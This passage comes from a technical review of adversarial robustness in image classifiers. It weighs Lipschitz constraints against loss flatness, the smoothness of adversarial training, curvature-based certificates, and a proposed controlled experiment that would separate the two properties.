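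None of these causes makes the loss of accuracy unavoidable in principle. But for a network trained on 50,000 images, no known loss function or layer removes the trade-off between using features that predict the class well and using features that remain predictive under perturbation.

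## Can a network be trained for both properties at once?

Lipschitz layers and caps on layer norms limit the global Lipschitz constant L, while sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), weight perturbation and penalties on relative sharpness (κ) flatten the loss. Researchers could combine these methods, but no published study appears to have varied L and κ separately and then measured robustness. The closest experiments vary only one of the two, or combine similar methods for another purpose.

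### The closest experiments

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with the same clean accuracy, about 45%. They trained one with Muon, an optimizer whose weight updates have a limited spectral norm, and capped each layer's singular values, which gave a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. They trained the other with weight decay and AdamW, a more common optimizer, which gave a bound of 7,618.8. In adversarial attacks on 2,000 test images, the capped network was more accurate when the perturbations had larger ℓ2 norms.

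These bounds appear to use root-mean-square lengths, as in the paper's other experiments. In ordinary ℓ2 terms they would be about 0.87 and 435. Matching clean accuracy makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of L, because the optimizers differed and the capped network gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images. The comparison also doesn't include flatness.

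A Lipschitz bound can also limit sensitivity to weight changes, as Newhouse and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, and the rest of the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Changing W by E then moves the logits by at most ‖E‖ · ‖a‖, where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm. If a has length 10, a weight change of norm 0.01 moves the logits by at most 0.1. This limits how steeply the loss changes with the weights, but κ can still be large if the network is uncertain.

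Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, combined Muon with a version of SAM that limits the spectral norm of the perturbation to each weight matrix. On ImageNet, this combination had the best validation accuracy of the methods they compared, for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The limit applies to the perturbation, not the weights, so it doesn't bound the network's global Lipschitz constant. Validation accuracy also doesn't measure robustness.

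Muon with weight decay offers a simple way to bound the spectral norm of each matrix it updates. Each update adds at most η, the learning rate, to the norm, and weight decay of strength λ removes a fraction ηλ of it. The two balance at a norm of 1/λ, so a matrix that starts below this limit stays below it. With λ = 1, every matrix that Muon updates has a norm of at most 1. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and the product of the norms across 20 layers could reach 10²⁰. Attention, normalization and any layers trained with another optimizer would need their own constraints.

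Two other papers combine related methods. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) adds a penalty motivated by local Lipschitz constants and averages the weights over training, which tends to find flatter minima. The penalty outperformed the other regularizers tested under every attack, but it gives no global bound. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) adds adversarial weight perturbation to training that bounds the worst-case loss over permitted inputs. The perturbation simulates the rounding of weights in a compressed network, and the training doesn't require a low Lipschitz constant.

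Stutz and colleagues found that weight decay and weight clipping, which both keep weights small, improved the robustness and flatness of adversarially trained networks. Liang and Huang found that strongly reducing layer norms without adversarial training lowered robustness. Robust overfitting might explain the difference. Neither result tests the joint claim, because small weights don't reliably indicate a small global Lipschitz constant.

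*FAM* (2023) makes relative flatness part of the training objective, so κ can be adjusted directly. On an unconstrained network, training can reduce κ just by scaling up the logits. A Lipschitz bound on the whole network, including the last layer, would limit this, which is a practical reason to combine the two methods even though neither property is necessary for robustness.

### The obstacle in adversarial training

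In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021), Kanai, Yamada and colleagues identified a possible conflict between flatness in the input and smoothness in the weights. They studied the adversarial loss, the loss at the worst permitted version of each training input. They call a loss smooth if its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights. Gradient descent is generally more stable when this constant is small.

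Their analysis assumes that the loss at a fixed input changes at a limited rate as the weights change. It also assumes that the gradient in the weights changes at most A times as fast as the weights and at most B times as fast as the input. Liu and colleagues had used the same assumptions in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020). They showed that when the weights change by an amount t, the gradient of the adversarial loss changes by at most

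A·t + 2εB

where ε is the attack size. The second term doesn't shrink with t, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial loss is not smooth. But an upper bound that allows a jump doesn't prove that one occurs. Kanai and colleagues pointed out that the worst input also depends on the weights. If it moves at most C times as fast as they do, the adversarial loss is smooth with a constant of A + BC.

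For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst input depends on the attack's norm. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input by ε directly against the weight vector. As the weights change, this perturbation changes gradually, at a rate of at most ε divided by the length of the weight vector. An ℓ∞ attacker uses only the sign of each weight, so when a weight changes sign, the corresponding input coordinate jumps by 2ε, and the gradient can jump too.

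Deep networks have no such formula, but Kanai and colleagues derived a local result for attacks that end inside the permitted region:

1. At the worst input, the loss has a local peak, so its gradient in the input is zero.
2. If the weights change slightly, the peak moves to a nearby point where the gradient is again zero.
3. The sharper the peak, the less it has to move. If the loss curves downwards by at least c in every direction, the peak moves at most B/c times as fast as the weights.
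4. Using this rate for C gives a smoothness constant of A + B²/c.

Flattening the loss in the input reduces c, which increases this constant if A and B stay the same. With B = 1, reducing c from 2 to 0.1 raises the second term from 0.5 to 10. Kanai and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training.

They proved a similar result for ℓ2 attacks that end on the boundary of the permitted region. That proof doesn't extend to ℓ∞ attacks, where the region's boundary has corners. They also acknowledge that the worst input can switch from one local peak to another, and that PGD may not find the worst input at all.

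A lower Lipschitz constant usually reduces B as well as c, which weakens the obstacle. If every input change has a fraction a of its former effect, B is multiplied by a and c by a², so B²/c stays the same. This result is calculated from their formula and applies only while the attack still ends at a peak inside the permitted region.

For ℓ2 attacks that end on the boundary, c comes from a larger matrix that also includes the boundary's curvature. If the loss is linear in the input with slope s, the smallest singular value of this matrix is the smaller of 1 and s/ε. The worst input can therefore move gradually even when the loss has no curvature in the input. The linear classifier also has this property, because its score has no curvature.

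Kanai and colleagues also analysed the adversarial loss, whereas κ measures the curvature of the loss on clean images in the last layer's weights. Their analysis identifies a possible conflict during adversarial training, but it doesn't prove that a network can't have both a low L and a low κ. Walter and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they wrote in 2024 that smoothness in the input leads to a loss that isn't flat in the weights.

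### Smoothing the loss with Entropy-SGD

Kanai and colleagues tried to make adversarial training smoother with Entropy-SGD, which favours flat minima. Instead of using the loss at one set of weights θ, it minimizes

−log ∫ exp(−ℓ(θ′) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²) dθ′

Here ℓ(θ′) is the loss at other weights θ′, and γ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance from θ. A wide dip in the loss contributes more to the integral than a narrow one. Kanai and colleagues proved that if the original loss is never negative, the gradient of the new objective is continuous even where the gradient of the original loss is not.

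They trained networks with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and compared Entropy-SGD with ordinary gradient descent, with and without adversarial weight perturbation. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, averaged over three runs. The CIFAR-10 results use AutoAttack and the others use PGD.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | With Entropy-SGD | With weight perturbation | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
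| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.7 | 28.7 | 30.95 | 30.9 |

Entropy-SGD added 6 points on SVHN but only 1.0 to 1.4 points elsewhere. When training already included weight perturbation, Entropy-SGD added 1.5 points for the WideResNet, about 0.6 for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and nothing on CIFAR-100. Kanai and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on attacked test images, so all these results are somewhat optimistic. Stutz and colleagues also found that Entropy-SGD improved robustness at the end of adversarial training, though not in networks stopped early.

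The experiment doesn't test the proposed conflict directly. A direct test would reduce curvature with respect to the input by controlled amounts and measure how smoothness with respect to the weights changes. The experiment also provides little evidence about combining flatness with a low Lipschitz constant, because the training imposed no Lipschitz bound.

### Limiting slope and curvature in the input

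Other methods limit the loss's curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights, which relates more directly to attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced one such method, curvature regularization (CURE), in 2019. It penalizes the squared difference between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away, in a direction close to the steepest one.

For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4), the slope of the loss in the steepest direction is 1.90. Moving the image 0.05 in that direction raises the slope to 2.43. Dividing this increase by 0.05 gives 10.6, close to the exact curvature of 9.8 at the original image. CURE estimates curvature this way, using gradients instead of computing a Hessian.

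Walter and colleagues cite CURE as evidence that flattening the loss with respect to the input improves robustness. But a loss can be steep without curving, so CURE doesn't guarantee a low Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) uses "flatness" to refer to slope instead, and measures it by the largest input gradient within the attacker's reach, which is a local Lipschitz constant of the loss.

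A short Taylor argument shows how curvature can improve a certificate. Let m be the margin over one rival class, and s be the length of the margin's gradient at the image. Suppose the margin's slope is at most G everywhere, and its curvature is at most K. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, G is at most √2·L.

1. Using the slope limit alone, the margin after a change of size d is at least m − Gd. This gives the usual certified radius, m/G.
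2. Using the gradient at the image and the curvature limit, the margin is at least m − sd − ½Kd². It stays positive up to a distance of (√(s² + 2Km) − s)/K.
3. Using both limits, the slope at distance t is at most s + Kt until that value reaches G, and at most G from then on. If the margin is still positive when the slope reaches G, the certified radius is m/G + (G − s)²/(2GK). Otherwise it is the radius from step 2.

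The next table uses the margin of 0.7 and Lipschitz constant of 1 from the earlier certificate, with a local slope of s = 0.5.

| Curvature limit K | Slope limit only | Local slope and curvature | Both limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 1.245 | 1.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.439 | 0.554 |
| 50 | 0.495 | 0.158 | 0.501 |

With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each one. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies m, s, G and K by ten and leaves each radius unchanged. A curvature certificate for the logits therefore avoids the problem with κ, which is that a network can reduce κ by becoming more confident.

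The same expansion can prove that an adversarial example exists. Moving a distance d against the margin's gradient reduces the margin to at most m − sd + ½Kd². With K = 0.1, this bound reaches zero at d = 1.683, so the label must change somewhere between 1.245 and 1.683.

In 2020, Singla and Feizi developed curvature-based certificates for networks with smooth activation functions. They framed finding the nearest point on the decision boundary as an optimization problem, which a curvature bound makes convex under suitable conditions. They also penalized the bound during training to make the network easier to certify.

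A bound on the whole network's curvature can be calculated from the slope and curvature limits of its layers. If an inner function has slope and curvature limits L₁ and K₁, and an outer function has limits L₂ and K₂, their composition has curvature at most K₂L₁² + L₂K₁. Suppose a network has 20 layers, each with curvature limit K₀. The bound on the network's curvature is 20K₀ if each layer's slope limit is 1, but about 550 billion times K₀ if each slope limit is 2. A Lipschitz constraint therefore helps keep the curvature bound small enough to use.

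In 2022, Srinivas and colleagues used a decomposition of this kind to build low-curvature networks. They combined limits on layer slopes with a smooth activation function with trainable curvature. The networks were more robust than standard ones and had similar clean accuracy. In 2024, Entesari and colleagues developed another method for bounding curvature layer by layer. They used the bounds in training and to certify either robustness or the existence of an adversarial example.

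Results from fast adversarial training also link robustness to low curvature of the loss with respect to the input. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, the most robust of the compared regularizers also made the loss closest to linear in the adversarial direction. The regularizers differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that lower curvature caused the robustness.

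Curvature bounds don't fit the strongest current Lipschitz networks well. ReLU, MaxMin and the absolute value all have kinks where the slope jumps, so no finite K bounds their curvature. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, is a smooth replacement for ReLU with curvature of at most β/4. Raising β brings it closer to ReLU but weakens the curvature bound.

The possible gain is also small in networks where the margin's slope near the image, s, is close to the global limit, G. If s = G, as for the signed distance to the boundary, the curvature term adds nothing. Curvature information is most useful when s is far below G.

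### A controlled experiment

Testing the joint claim requires networks with high and low L, and with high and low κ at each L. Spectral caps of different strengths could control L, and SAM or a penalty on κ could control flatness. The architecture, optimizer and training data should stay the same. Walter and colleagues varied κ by rescaling the last layer because this gives more precise control than SAM, but rescaling can't change prediction robustness.

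In a network with orthogonal layers, SAM should perturb the free parameters that define each layer's matrix, because an arbitrary change to the matrix itself usually breaks the Lipschitz constraint. SAM would then search only among weight changes that respect the constraint, and couldn't enlarge the logits by scaling the matrix.

Clean accuracy has to match across the four groups, which researchers could achieve by training many networks and selecting those with similar accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 small CIFAR-10 networks in one comparison, so a search of this size is practical. Stopping the more accurate networks early would be a poor substitute because early stopping also affects flatness.

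The networks being compared also have to match in confidence. Multiplying each network's logits by a suitable constant after training can equalize average confidence without changing any decision. Researchers should measure κ and the whole network's L after this rescaling. They should also compare images with similar individual confidence, since two networks with the same average can have different distributions of confidence.

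Matching confidence sets a minimum for κ. With two classes, κ is at least g²p(1 − p), where g is the gap between the logits and p is the probability of one class. When p is 0.9, the minimum is 0.43. Values above the minimum mean that some of the weights or features contribute little to the gap. A useless constant feature would raise κ in this way, so the experiment should also measure flatness in the other layers.

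The usual certified radius depends on the margin and L but not on κ, so if two networks have the same margins and the same L, a difference in flatness can't change their certified accuracy. Complete verification of small networks could detect an effect of flatness that this certificate misses. For larger networks, researchers could run AutoAttack at several ℓ2 perturbation sizes and record the rise in loss. They should adjust the logit scale during the attacks to avoid gradient masking.

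The main question is whether the benefit of flatness depends on L:

| Hypothesis | Effect of lowering κ when L is high | Effect of lowering κ when L is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flatness has no separate effect | none | none |
| Flatness helps regardless of L | gain | similar gain |
| Flatness helps mainly with a low L | little or no gain | clear gain |

Only the last pattern would be evidence that combining the two properties has a special benefit. The experiment would need several training runs for each group, because many of the gains from flatter training have been only 1 to 3 points. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about plus or minus 1 point.
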